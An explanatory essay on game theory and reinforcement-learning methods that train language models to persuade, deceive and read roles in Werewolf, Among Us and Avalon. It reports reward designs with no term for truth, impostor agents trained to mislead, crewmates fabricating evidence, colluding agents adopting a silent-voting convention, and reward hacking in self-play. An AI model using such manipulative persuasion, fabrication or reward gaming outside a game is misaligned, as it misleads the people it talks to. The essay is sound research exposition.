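Suppose a department tells a budget office how much money a project needs, on a scale from 0 to 100, and always wants 10 more than the true figure. The office wants to grant exactly what the project needs, and considers every figure equally likely. It can't trust a precise request, because the department would add 10. But it can believe "less than 30" or "more than 30", and then grant the middle of the range, which is 15 or 65. A department that needs exactly 30 would like 40, halfway between the two grants. If it needs less than 30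 it prefers 15, and if it needs more it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie about the range.

If the department wanted only 5 more than the true figure, three ranges would be possible. If it wanted at least 25 more, its statements would carry no information. This fits Crawford and Sobel's general result that communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

In Werewolf, the villagers don't know whether a speaker shares their interests or opposes them. Suppose that the seer claims to be the seer on a given day with probability 0.5, and that each of the two werewolves falsely makes the same claim with probability w. A villager with no other information hears a player make the claim. The probability that this player is the seer is

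0.5 / (0.5 + 2w)

If werewolves never make the claim, the probability is 1. If each makes it with probability 0.25, the probability falls to 1/2. If they make it as often as the seer does, it falls to 1/3, which is no better than picking one of the three possible claimants at random. The wording is the same in all three cases, so how persuasive the claim is depends on how often werewolves make it.

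A frozen listener model can't adjust in this way. It may start out sceptical because its training text contained many false claims, but it doesn't become more sceptical as the speaker learns to lie more often. A werewolf in training could raise w from 0.25 to 0.5 without making the claim less effective. If the listeners learned from experience, the claim would become less persuasive, even when a truthful seer made it.

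Bayesian persuasion lets the speaker make a kind of commitment that Werewolf players cannot. In the standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt, while the judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without evidence the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor can do better by publicly committing to an investigation and to reporting whatever it finds. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. That is 30% + 70% × 3/7 = 60% of all defendants, and half of them are guilty. The judge knows how the investigation works, but an incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so convicting is no worse than acquitting and the prosecutor can get a conviction 60% of the time.

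By the same arithmetic, if villagers trust any claimant who is at least as likely as not to be the seer, the werewolves would do best to keep w at exactly 0.25. But they can't commit to that figure, and as long as the villagers trust the claim, each werewolf is tempted to make it more often. As Kamenica (2019) explains, the sender in Bayesian persuasion usually commits to a rule that gives the probability of each message for each possible truth, whereas a Werewolf player is committed only to what they have already said.

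Frechette (2017) connects the two theories in an experiment. The sender chooses a rule for reporting the colour of a ball, and the receiver sees the rule. The sender then learns the colour and can secretly change the report. The receiver gets the original rule's message with probability ρ and the revised message otherwise. This is Bayesian persuasion when ρ is 1 and the receiver can't verify messages, and cheap talk when ρ is 0. Werewolf is close to cheap talk, although the real seer may object to a false seer's claim.

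*The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022), a theoretical study of leaders who can only rule out some of their options, concludes that the precise form of a commitment matters more than commitment as such. The form matters here too, because six units of output lower the price whatever firm 2 believes, while "I am the seer" can't be unsaid but helps the speaker only if it changes what somebody thinks. Werewolf's turn-taking resembles Stackelberg's model, but the credibility of what players say is a problem of cheap talk. Part of that problem is how listeners learn, which a fixed model of the listener leaves out.

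### The reply

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they solve only part of the game. They argue mainly that nobody can solve the whole game in free language, and that restricting players to a short list of moves would lose differences like the one between Ben's two speeches. Looking one reply ahead reduces the problem to choosing one utterance in a known situation. It also lets them train on single turns from recorded games, without playing a game to the end to score each change in wording.

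They also argue that people talk this way. A human player thinks something like "if I say this, she'll probably say that", and does not work out an equilibrium. This is plausible, but they offer no experimental evidence, and it doesn't cover all of how players reason. Carla's first question to Ben was why a seer would reveal himself so early. A player who asks that is considering what kind of person would say such a thing, which is the reasoning a cheap-talk model describes.

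The tractability argument is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the Stackelberg framing. Predicting a reply and choosing words that make it more favorable to the speaker is a sensible shortcut if agents trained that way win more games, even without a theorem to justify it.

Another advantage, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that the same trained model can handle games of different lengths and sizes, because each turn is a separate game whose outcome becomes the starting point for the next. But this separation also means that a speech's score leaves out the risks it creates for later turns. If David falsely claims to be the seer and the next speaker agrees with him, his speech earns its full score at once, even though he must then invent a new inspection result every morning without contradicting himself.

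## Training a model to reword utterances for the next speaker's reply

Zhang and colleagues use three language models. A strong commercial model, the backend, plays the game and drafts what to say. A small open model, the *Refiner*, rewords the draft and is the only one of the three that is trained. During training, another open model, the *Measurer*, estimates how likely the next speaker is to give certain replies to each rewording.

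They chose this arrangement because commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 reason better than small open ones, but outsiders can't freely retrain the commercial models or look up the probability that they would give a particular reply. Researchers can do both with open models.

### Six replies and a draft

Training starts from a single turn in a recorded game. The backend receives the rules, the speaker's hidden role, the public state of the game and everything the players have said so far. It writes the three helpful (*desired*) and three harmful (*undesired*) replies in the first person, as the next player. If Player 1 wants to vote out Player 3, for example, Player 2 might agree and promise to vote against Player 3 in a desired reply, or call the accusation baseless and suspect Player 1 instead in an undesired one.

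In a separate step, the backend drafts the *base utterance* using the ordinary game prompt, which sets a limit of 100 words. It doesn't use the six replies, and the Refiner doesn't receive them either. The Refiner's input is the draft, the speaker's role and the public record, with an instruction to make the draft more persuasive while keeping it natural and "staying true to your role". It writes a short analysis of the situation and then the new wording.

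The six replies therefore serve only to score the result. The Refiner can't target a particular reply, so it has to learn what kinds of wording tend to lead to helpful ones.

### A seer who doesn't mention the inspection

In Zhang and colleagues' Werewolf example, Player 2 is the seer, and Players 4 and 5 are the werewolves. On the first day, Player 4 complained that Player 1 was too eager to direct the conversation, and Player 5 said that Player 4 had a point. The vote tied and nobody was eliminated, although the stated rules break ties at random. That night the seer inspected Player 5 and learned that they were a werewolf. The guardian saved the werewolves' target, so six players are still alive on the second day.

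In the backend's blunt draft, Player 2 claims to be the seer, gives the result of the inspection and calls for a vote against Player 5. The Refiner's version leaves out both the role and the inspection. Player 2 instead argues that Player 4's attack on Player 1 felt like a diversion and that Player 5's "quick, silent agreement was very suspicious to me". Player 2 then announces a vote against Player 5 and asks the next speaker, "Player 3, you are a logical player, what is your read on this?" Player 3 calls this a strong point and promises to vote against Player 5 too.

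The Refiner has changed the backend's choice of move here as well as the wording, since revealing a role and arguing from someone's behaviour are different moves. It still accuses the right player because the draft named Player 5. The public record doesn't contain the seer's inspections, so the draft was the Refiner's only source for this one.

According to the commentary, the draft would have exposed the seer to immediate danger, while the new version builds a coalition without giving away sensitive information. Staying hidden benefits a seer, but the training reward doesn't measure that benefit. It also carries a risk, because if the werewolves kill Player 2 the next night, the village never learns what the inspection found.

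The choice of desired replies may explain the change of move. In the desired reply shown in the example, Player 3 agrees with Player 2 and argues that Player 5 has contributed little and sided with Player 4. A role claim might have won the same vote, but Player 3 would have talked about the claim instead. If the other desired replies were similar, the argument from yesterday's behaviour would have scored better than a role claim even if the two were equally good at winning votes.

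Player 3, a villager, was also a receptive listener, having voted against Player 4 on the first day and so having reason to welcome a case against Player 4's supporter. The example doesn't include Player 3's answer to the blunt draft, and it ends before the vote.

### Scoring a rewording

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To score a reply, the program places it after the Measurer's prompt, as if the next player had just said it, and reads off the probability of each token. The Measurer doesn't write anything. The logarithm of the whole reply's probability is

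log P(y | u, c) = Σⱼ log p(wⱼ | w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁, u, c)

Here y is the reply, with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, u is the rewording, and c is the rest of the prompt, including the rules, the earlier conversation and the next player's role. Σⱼ sums over all the tokens, and p is the probability of one token given what comes before it.

A reply of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.05, and the logarithm of that is about −3. More likely replies have logarithms closer to zero. Multiplying dozens of small probabilities can give a number too small for a computer to handle accurately, and adding their logarithms instead avoids this.

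The reward for the rewording uᵢ is

R(uᵢ) = Σₖ log P(yₖ⁺ | uᵢ, c) − Σₖ log P(yₖ⁻ | uᵢ, c)

where y₁⁺, y₂⁺ and y₃⁺ are the desired replies and y₁⁻, y₂⁻ and y₃⁻ are the undesired ones.

Suppose Ben, the seer from the invented game, is about to accuse David, and Carla speaks next. In the real method, the Refiner samples eight rewordings, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. The sums in this table are invented, and the last column is explained below.

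| Rewording | Desired sum | Undesired sum | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim to be the seer | −60 | −55 | −5 | −1.48 |
| Claim with a warning about David's counter-claim | −52 | −58 | 6 | 1.23 |
| Claim with a demand that everybody take sides now | −50 | −53 | 3 | 0.49 |
| Plea for a calm discussion | −58 | −58 | 0 | −0.25 |

The demand that Carla take sides makes the desired replies most likely, but it also makes her more likely to turn on Ben. It scores lower than the warning because it raises the desired sum by 2 and the undesired sum by 5 relative to the warning. Without subtracting the undesired sum, the reward would credit Ben simply for making Carla talk about his accusation. A reward based only on the desired replies would rank the demand first, and a Refiner trained with that reward played slightly worse than the full version.

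### Comparing rewordings with one another

The Refiner needs to learn which rewording of the same draft did better, and a reward of 6 means little on its own. If the backend happens to pick desired replies that Carla would probably give anyway, every rewording scores high, while on another turn every rewording may score low.

Proximal Policy Optimization, which Wu and colleagues used for the Thinker, handles this with a second network, called a critic, that learns to predict the reward. When the policy is a language model, the critic is typically about as large, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematical problems, introduced a cheaper method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. GRPO has no critic. It samples several texts for the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

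Aᵢ = (R(uᵢ) − μ) / σ

A is the *advantage*, μ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures their spread. Ben's four rewards have a mean of 1 and differ from it by −6, 5, 2 and −1, so σ is √((36 + 25 + 4 + 1)/4), or about 4.06. Dividing each difference by σ gives the advantages in the table. Training will make the warning and the demand more likely, and the bare claim and the plea less likely.

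Zhang and colleagues describe the reward as measuring how far an utterance shifts the next player's replies, but the formula leaves out how probable those replies would be after the original draft. Including this would subtract the same number from every reward in the group, so the advantages and the training wouldn't change. But because the advantages compare rewordings only with each other, the Refiner learns to do better than its own other attempts, not necessarily better than the draft. If all eight rewordings were worse than the draft, the best would still have a positive advantage.

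Dividing by σ also removes the scale of the rewards. If Ben's rewards were −0.05, 0.06, 0.03 and 0, the advantages would be the same as before, although the four speeches would barely differ in their effect on Carla. This probably matters when the next speaker is the current speaker's secret partner, as in the Avalon example, because a listener model that knows the partner's role would expect agreement after almost any wording. Training would then give the small remaining differences as much weight as the difference between persuading a doubtful villager and failing to.

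*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than related methods, because the advantage depends entirely on comparison within the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question. With only eight samples, one odd rewording can noticeably shift the average that the others are compared with.

### Updating the Refiner

The update changes the Refiner's weights, written θ, to raise this quantity:

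J(θ) = E[ (1/n) Σᵢ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β D(πθ ‖ πref) ]

with

ρᵢ = πθ(uᵢ | x) / πold(uᵢ | x)

E is the average over training turns, n is the number of rewordings (here eight), and x is the Refiner's prompt, including the draft. πθ(uᵢ | x) is the probability that the Refiner with its new weights writes the rewording uᵢ, and πold(uᵢ | x) is the probability under the weights that produced the sample. The ratio ρᵢ starts at 1 and rises above 1 if the update makes the rewording more likely.

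Without limits, the update could make the best rewording in one small sample far too likely. The clip function prevents this by replacing any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Ben's warning has an advantage of 1.23. If the new weights make it 1.1 times as likely, it contributes 1.1 × 1.23 = 1.35. The contribution reaches its maximum of 1.48 at 1.2 times, so making the warning even more likely gains nothing. The bare claim has an advantage of −1.48. Making it 0.8 times as likely improves its contribution from −1.48 to −1.18, and reducing its likelihood further gains nothing. But if the update mistakenly makes the bare claim 1.5 times as likely, it contributes −2.22. Taking the minimum of the two terms keeps that penalty in full, so later steps can correct the mistake.

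This formula uses one ratio for the whole speech, as does the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), while *DeepSeekMath* calculates a ratio for each token and averages over the text. With a single ratio, small changes in the tokens' probabilities compound. If each token of a 100-token speech becomes 0.2% more likely, the whole speech becomes 22% more likely, which is past the limit.

The last term keeps the Refiner close to a reference model πref, which is normally the model as it was before training. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it for each token as

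πref/πθ − log(πref/πθ) − 1

If the trained model gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the penalty before weighting is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. Both papers set the weight β to 0.04, so the weighted penalty for that token is only about 0.008. Only this penalty and the instruction in the prompt push the Refiner to keep writing normal language, because the reward doesn't check whether a speech is readable.

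### From recorded games to live play

Zhang and colleagues recorded 500 matches of each of the three games, with every player running on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude 3.5 Haiku, chosen at random. The players spoke their draft utterances without rewording them. The researchers then randomly picked 4,000 speaking turns from each game for training.

The Refiner is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights. Training leaves these weights fixed and changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter adjusts a large table of weights by adding the product of two thin tables learned in training. At the researchers' chosen rank of 16, adjusting a 4,000 by 4,000 table takes 128,000 new numbers instead of 16 million. Training went through the data three times, took about 50 hours on four A800 GPUs and produced a separate Refiner for each game.

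Generating eight rewordings for each of 4,000 turns, and doing this three times, produces 96,000 rewordings per game. Scoring each rewording against six replies requires 576,000 reply scores but no further matches.

During a real game, the backend drafts an utterance, the Refiner rewords it once, and the other players see the result. The program doesn't name any replies or run the Measurer, so it doesn't need to know the next player's role. Since the Refiner only needs a draft, the researchers could also attach it to other agents, including the one that Xu and colleagues trained on clusters of statements.

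The recorded games contain no refined speeches, so the Refiner did not train on two situations it has to handle in live play: conversations that its own earlier speeches have changed and, sometimes, opponents who use a Refiner too.

### The Measurer is not the listener

According to the paper's text, the Measurer is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times the size of the Refiner. The caption of the method diagram instead describes the two as copies of the same open model. The text names both models exactly, so the caption is probably wrong. If the Measurer were a copy of the Refiner, it would probably predict other players less well, and the Refiner would be learning to persuade a model very similar to itself.

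Even the larger model is only a proxy for the players in the recorded games, which ran on models from other companies. If a phrase works on Qwen but not on Gemini, the Refiner is still rewarded for it. The Measurer's prompt has the same format as the players' prompts, but the line for the player's current plan reads "None", so a werewolf who has already decided to attack Ben may look more open to persuasion than they are.

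Zhang and colleagues compared the desired replies with real ones. They saved the Werewolf Refiner after each pass through the data and had each version play 200 matches against ReAct agents. They sampled 500 exchanges from these matches and had a model name three desired replies for each. They used an embedding model to measure how similar the next player's real reply was to the desired ones. The average similarity rose from 0.53 before training to 0.65, 0.71 and 0.73 after the first, second and third passes.

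This is good evidence that the training carried over to a listener other than the Measurer, since the players in these matches ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It's weaker evidence that the listeners agreed more often. Embeddings reflect the topic as well as the opinion, so "Player 5 is a werewolf" and "Player 5 is not a werewolf" can have fairly similar embeddings. The researchers don't report similarity to the undesired replies, which might have risen too, as they did after Ben's demand.

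Unlike the speaker, the Measurer has the next player's true role in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues say this makes the reward more accurate, which is reasonable because the real next player also knows that role. But the backend chooses the six replies without access to the role, so it may aim for one the next player would never give, such as a werewolf's promise to vote against their own partner. The Refiner doesn't have access to the role either. It can learn wording that works on a typical listener, but it can adapt to a villager or a werewolf only as far as the conversation reveals the player's role.

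### What the score leaves out

Because a reply's score is a sum over tokens, long replies count for more. Suppose a rewording raises the logarithm of every token's probability by 0.1. A reply of 10 tokens then gains 1 point and a reply of 40 tokens gains 4. If the backend writes short desired replies and one long undesired reply, the long one can determine which rewording scores highest. The formula doesn't divide each score by the reply's length, which would remove this imbalance.

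The reward also ignores how likely the six replies are overall. Suppose Ben says something so strange that Carla would almost certainly change the subject. The desired sum might fall to −90 and the undesired sum to −100. The reward would then be 10, higher than for any speech in the table, even though Carla would be far less likely to support him. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues say the speaker aims to maximise the difference between the probabilities of desired and undesired replies. That difference would be close to zero for the strange speech, but the reward they use is a difference between logarithms. The penalty for moving away from the reference model makes such speeches less likely without ruling them out.

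Zhang and colleagues report that training tends to make the utterances longer, which is an unwanted effect. They suspect that the Refiner adds rhetorical detail to raise its reward, and they propose a length penalty.

The reward also contains no term for truth. The same formula scores a seer's true accusation and a werewolf's false one, and it doesn't penalize a false detail that makes the desired replies more likely. The seer's speech contains a small example. Player 2 calls Player 5's agreement with Player 4 "silent," but Player 5 said aloud on the first day that Player 4 had a point. Player 3, who was there, answers, "I remember that from yesterday."

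## Rewarding changed beliefs, changed votes or victory

The Refiner's reward is only a prediction of how one listener will reply. Other researchers reward agents for what actually happens after they speak. Some reward a speaker when listeners become more confident of the truth, some when listeners vote as the speaker wanted, and some only when the speaker's side wins. Winning is the player's goal, but by the end of a game it is hard to tell which words helped.

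### Beliefs about the impostor

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward changed beliefs. They use a simplified version of the video game Among Us. In their training games, one impostor hides among four crewmates on a small grid of rooms. The crewmates carry out tasks while the impostor tries to kill them. Anyone who finds a body can report it, which starts a discussion. Each living player speaks twice, in messages of at most 20 tokens, and then votes on whom to eject. The crew wins by ejecting the impostor or finishing every task. The impostor wins when only one crewmate is left.

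Players in this game can have eyewitness evidence to share. A crewmate may have seen Green walking away from the room where the body lay, whereas an ordinary villager in Werewolf has little to go on except what people say and how they vote.

Before the discussion and between messages, the program prompts each living crewmate to name the player they would eject if they had to vote immediately. The answers don't affect the game. For each name, the program records the probability given by the crewmate's model, and Sarkar and colleagues use the probability given to the true impostor as a stand-in for belief.

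They use these probabilities first to train listening. The listening loss, a number that training tries to lower, is

L = −log π(q | τ)

Here q is a vote for the true impostor, τ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard, and π is the probability that the crewmate's model assigns to that vote. The loss is 1.39 when that probability is 0.25 and 0.22 when it is 0.8. No human examples are necessary, because the program records who the impostor is.

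The speaking reward goes to the crewmate who has just spoken. It is the change in the crew's total belief in the true impostor:

B = Σₖ πₖ(q | τₖ)

r = B(after the message) − B(before the message)

The sum covers all living crewmates. Suppose three of them give the true impostor probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and a message changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. B rises from 0.9 to 1.3, so the speaker earns 0.4. If the next crewmate's message confuses everyone and B falls to 1.1, that crewmate loses 0.2. Each message counts only from where the previous one left off, so speakers get no credit for what others have already achieved. (The formula does include the speaker's own belief, so a message that convinced only its author would still earn something.)

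This reward covers the whole crew, while the Refiner's covers one player. It also uses the beliefs of players who are still learning, whereas the Measurer is frozen. If a certain kind of message keeps misleading these players, the listening loss trains them to give such messages less weight.

### What the speaking reward added

Sarkar and colleagues used RWKV, a type of language model that processes long texts with little compute, because one player's record of a game often runs to tens of thousands of tokens. Without training, the versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters each won less than 20% of their games as the crew. The smaller model did much better after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for winning and for completing tasks. Adding the listening loss and the speaking reward then doubled its win rate.

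Reinforcement learning alone was poor at teaching crewmates whom to vote for. Even a model that had already learned to identify the impostor soon went back to voting for every player with equal probability. A crewmate can vote correctly and lose, or vote for an innocent player and win, because the result also depends on the other players' votes. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether any one player voted correctly.

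The listening loss greatly raised the win rate, and Sarkar and colleagues call the further gain from the speaking reward relatively small. They explain the small gain by saying that the language model already tended to share its suspicions, and that these messages became useful once the other players knew how to interpret them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training listeners than for training speakers.

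Those results come from games against an impostor with only listening training. The researchers then trained impostors too, reversing the sign of the speaking reward so that an impostor gained when the crew became less sure. The impostors learned to imitate crewmates' speech and to accuse somebody else. After the two sides had trained against each other for a few rounds, the crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

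The reward encourages crewmates to persuade others of the truth, since a crewmate who makes a convincing case against an innocent player will usually lose points. But a crewmate can still earn a reward by using false evidence to support a true conclusion. In one printed game, Yellow finds Purple's body in room (2,0). Green then claims that Red killed Blue in a different room, although Blue is alive and speaks next. Red is the impostor, and the crew votes Red out. If Green's false claim made the others more confident that Red was the impostor, Green earned a reward for it. Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates often made up evidence, but they don't know whether this is a flaw of small models with poor recall or would persist in larger ones.

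When all the crewmates learned together, they also sometimes found a way to win without discussion. They stayed silent, so only the impostor spoke, and everybody voted for whoever had spoken. This won almost every game at first, but it would fail if the impostor knew about it or if one crewmate didn't. The researchers prevented it by keeping one crewmate's model fixed during training, so the others had to play with a crewmate that didn't share their conventions.

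### A Minion who steers votes

Rewarding an agent for changing listeners' beliefs requires access to the listeners' probabilities. But votes are visible no matter which model or person casts them, and they decide the game. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, mainly at Peking University and Alibaba, trained five small models to influence votes (*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, preprint, October 2026).

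Their first test uses One Night Werewolf with a Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf wins. During the discussion, the Minion chooses a player other than the werewolf to blame. The Minion's reward is higher when the other players vote for that player and not for the werewolf. The researchers let the Minion choose because an assigned target might be someone nobody would plausibly suspect.

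When the Minion chooses its own target, the share of votes for that target can rise without any persuasion, because the Minion can learn to blame whoever is already under suspicion. The share of votes that avoid the werewolf is better evidence of persuasion, because the Minion can't raise it just by predicting how others will vote.

### Voting before and after a message

The team-approval test in Avalon deals with this problem. The trained agent sees the state of the game and a proposed mission team, and has to get the others to approve or reject it. The others first vote without hearing from the agent. The agent then writes one public message, and they vote again. The reward depends on whether the second vote goes the intended way, with an extra amount for votes that the message moved. The *follow shift* is

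F = (share voting the intended way after the message) − (share voting that way before)

If one of the four other players approves the team before the message and three approve it afterward, the follow shift is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

The table compares the first 20 training steps with the last 20. All the figures are gains in percentage points.

| Model | Votes for the Minion's target | Votes that avoid the werewolf | Wins for the werewolf's side | Avalon votes that end as intended |
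|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 28.7 | 36.5 | 48.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 12.2 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 10.6 |

As the Minion, DeepSeek-7B improved greatly, Qwen2.5-7B improved clearly, and the other three changed by only a few points. In four separate runs, the share of votes for Qwen2.5-7B's target rose by 7 to 26 points, and the model's messages became longer each time.

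In Avalon, every model gained at least 10 points. The first vote shows roughly how the players would have voted anyway. It is an imperfect control because a model can vote differently when asked the same question twice, as Li and colleagues found when they replayed saved games. But that noise is present early and late in training, so it is unlikely to explain a steady rise. The task is probably easier than the Minion's because the vote directly follows a single message about a definite proposal, whereas the Minion has to find a plausible scapegoat and other players can respond before anyone votes.

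For complete games, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues define a general influence reward:

R_inf = (1/N) Σ m(u, A, z)

The sum covers the N messages that the program scores. For each message, u is the effect the speaker intended, A is what the other players did next, and z is the hidden roles. The function m measures whether the other players acted as the speaker intended. For a villager's message, it counts players who follow the speaker towards voting out a werewolf. For a werewolf's message, it counts village players who suspect one another or avoid voting for a werewolf.

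The paper doesn't describe a preliminary vote in complete games. Without one, a villager who calls for a vote to eliminate David when everyone already planned to vote that way gets the same reward as a villager who changed the others' minds.

### When only winning counts

The simplest reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tried it in six games. In each game they trained one player, whose role varied, while untrained models played the others.

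In Werewolf, the average reward peaked near 0.88 but ended near 0.38. In One Night Werewolf it ended about where it had started, and in Avalon it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Secret Hitler, a game of elections and secret policies, had the highest final average at 0.63, only slightly above its average of 0.61 over the whole of training.

Some of this instability may come from small samples. Several of the reported values are close to multiples of 1/8, as they would be if each point on the curve averaged eight games. In that case, 0.88 would be seven wins and 0.38 would be three. An agent with a steady 60% chance of winning would win seven or more of eight games about one time in nine, and three or fewer about one time in six.

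The deeper difficulty is known as the credit-assignment problem: working out which of many actions deserves the credit for a result. Take Ben's two speeches from the example of a leader and a follower. The short one gave him a 38% chance of winning and the longer one 46%. Before the expected difference is even twice its standard error, Ben would need to play about

4 × (0.38 × 0.62 + 0.46 × 0.54) / 0.08² ≈ 300

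games with each speech, and everything else in those games would have to be comparable. In practice, Ben also votes, speaks again the next day and depends on what five other players do. GRPO, in the form used here, gives all of his moves in a game the same score. If the village wins after Ben votes for an innocent player, training makes that vote more likely. If he gives an excellent speech and Felix ignores it, training makes the speech less likely. These errors cancel out over enough games, but it can take a great many.

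A further experiment supports this explanation. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues kept the reward for winning but trained separate Avalon agents in four fixed roles. Only the Assassin improved steadily, while results for Merlin, the Servant and the Minion were noisy. The Assassin's guess at Merlin's identity can decide the game, so its improvement largely reflects that one decision. The trained Assassin also talked less, often giving short replies that agreed with the others before making its guess at the end. The reward for winning had taught it to read the other players, but apparently gave it little reason to persuade them.

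### Better results from the same reward

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, also reward only the game's result, apart from a penalty for badly formatted moves, and report large gains. They trained Qwen3-4B on six-player Werewolf and two secret-word games, Undercover and Insider, then tested it on those games and on three it hadn't trained on: Spyfall, Chameleon and Resistance, which resembles Avalon without Merlin.

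The model first learned to imitate the turns of stronger models in games those models had won. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the policy played one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B, a larger model, played the other side. In the tests, the policy played a whole team against Gemma.

| Qwen3-4B's win rate | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates |
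|---|---|---|---|
| Games used in training | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% |
| Other games | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% |

He et al. contrast their result with the finding that rewards for winning don't reliably teach social deduction. Several differences in method could explain why the results differ, but neither group tested them separately.

Imitation training is one way to make victory a more useful reward. It teaches a model to make sensible moves in the right format, so the model wins some games by playing well and a win is better evidence of good play. The untrained models in the six-game experiment did not have this preparation.

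The comparisons in the study by He and colleagues may also have been fairer. They played each starting position eight times, with the same roles and seats, and compared the eight results, so an agent got no credit for drawing an easy role. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues compared games from the same or "comparable" conditions. If those conditions included different roles, an agent could earn a high score mostly for being a werewolf.

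The training also covered nearly 52,000 games, since each of the 180 updates used 36 starting positions played eight times each. Over that many games, errors in assigning credit had many chances to cancel out. He and colleagues also measured progress on 720 fixed positions, while the results for the six games come from rewards during training, which would fluctuate even if the agent stayed the same.

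The gain on new games is less certain than the table suggests. A second run with the same recipe reached a win rate of 81.4% on the training games but only 38.1% on new games, slightly below the imitation-trained model. The main run's 54.4% comes from its best checkpoint on new games. After 60 more updates, its win rate had dropped to 44.7% on new games while still rising on the training games. Ten further runs, with half as many games per update and no selection of the best checkpoint, averaged 75.0% on the training games and 45.8% on new games. A gain of about 6 points on new games is therefore a safer estimate than 15.

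### When one model plays everybody

He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one policy playing both teams. The policy at first improved as fast as with the main method, reaching 68.6% on the training games after 40 updates without playing against Gemma. Near the 90th update it collapsed, producing text until it reached the length limit, and restarting it didn't help.

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain one way that self-play goes wrong. Their model plays every seat in Werewolf. Players on the winning side receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, with a reduction for players who were eliminated early. Because one side wins every finished game, werewolves who repeat the game's instructions or mix several languages are still rewarded if the villagers play even worse. Training then makes that nonsense more likely. This is a form of *reward hacking*,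 in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. The average reward doesn't reveal the problem, since it hardly depends on how well the players play.

Jiang and colleagues report that training failed easily until they took three precautions. They started from a model trained on games between human experts. They had GPT-5 check whether each speech was natural, showed some reasoning and used the right format, and removed the turn's reward if the speech failed. They also stopped training when too many turns failed this check or the model's output became increasingly random.

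They deal with credit assignment by training a critic, which updates its estimate of the final reward as the game goes on. In its simplest form, the credit for a turn is

Aₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

where V is the critic's estimate before and after the turn, r is any reward received at that point, and γ is a discount on later rewards. If the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.6 after Ben speaks, his speech gets credit of about 0.2 even if the village later loses. The method also blends in what happens on later turns, then spreads each turn's credit over its tokens. This is more precise than giving every turn the same score, but only as good as the critic's estimates.

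With the trained model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Jiang and colleagues don't report a matching figure for the village. They also found that werewolves who survived were more likely to have hidden their identity successfully (59%) than those who were eliminated (35%). That link is almost true by definition, and because the comparison is between players in the same games, it doesn't show that training increased concealment. The reward depended on GPT-5's judgments of the speeches as well as on victory.

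### Rewarding reading and influence together

A player who steers votes well but identifies werewolves poorly can hurt their own side. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues saw signs of this before training any models. They told village players to write down their beliefs about everyone's role, to plan how to influence the others, or to do both. Without these instructions, Qwen3-4B won 21% of its games. Planning influence alone reduced this to 12%, while doing both raised it to 34%. The effect was smaller in other models, and planning influence alone helped some of them.

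The researchers therefore combined the influence reward with one for *social reading*, which means inferring hidden roles and intentions from what players say and do. At certain points, the agent lists the players it suspects, and the program compares the list with the true roles:

F1 = 2 × correct names / (names listed + actual werewolves)

If there are two werewolves and the agent lists both of them and one other player, the score is 4/5. Listing everybody in a six-player game would score only 4/8, so the agent can't do well by suspecting everyone.

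Training improves models' ability to infer roles from game transcripts. When Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained models only on this task, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.78 in Avalon and from 0.46 to 0.65 in Werewolf. In Werewolf, the gains were larger on later days, when there was more evidence to use. The DeepSeek-7B curve for Avalon shouldn't count as evidence yet because, according to the preprint, it is a placeholder until a stable run is complete.

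An agent can also guess a role correctly for bad reasons. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) gives 1 point for a correct role and −1 for a wrong one, plus a reward for faithful reasoning. To calculate the reasoning reward, a second language model alters the game log and infers the player's role again from the altered version.

The joint reward for a complete game is

R = λ₁R_read + λ₂R_inf + λ₃R_aux − λ₄P_fmt − λ₅P_leak

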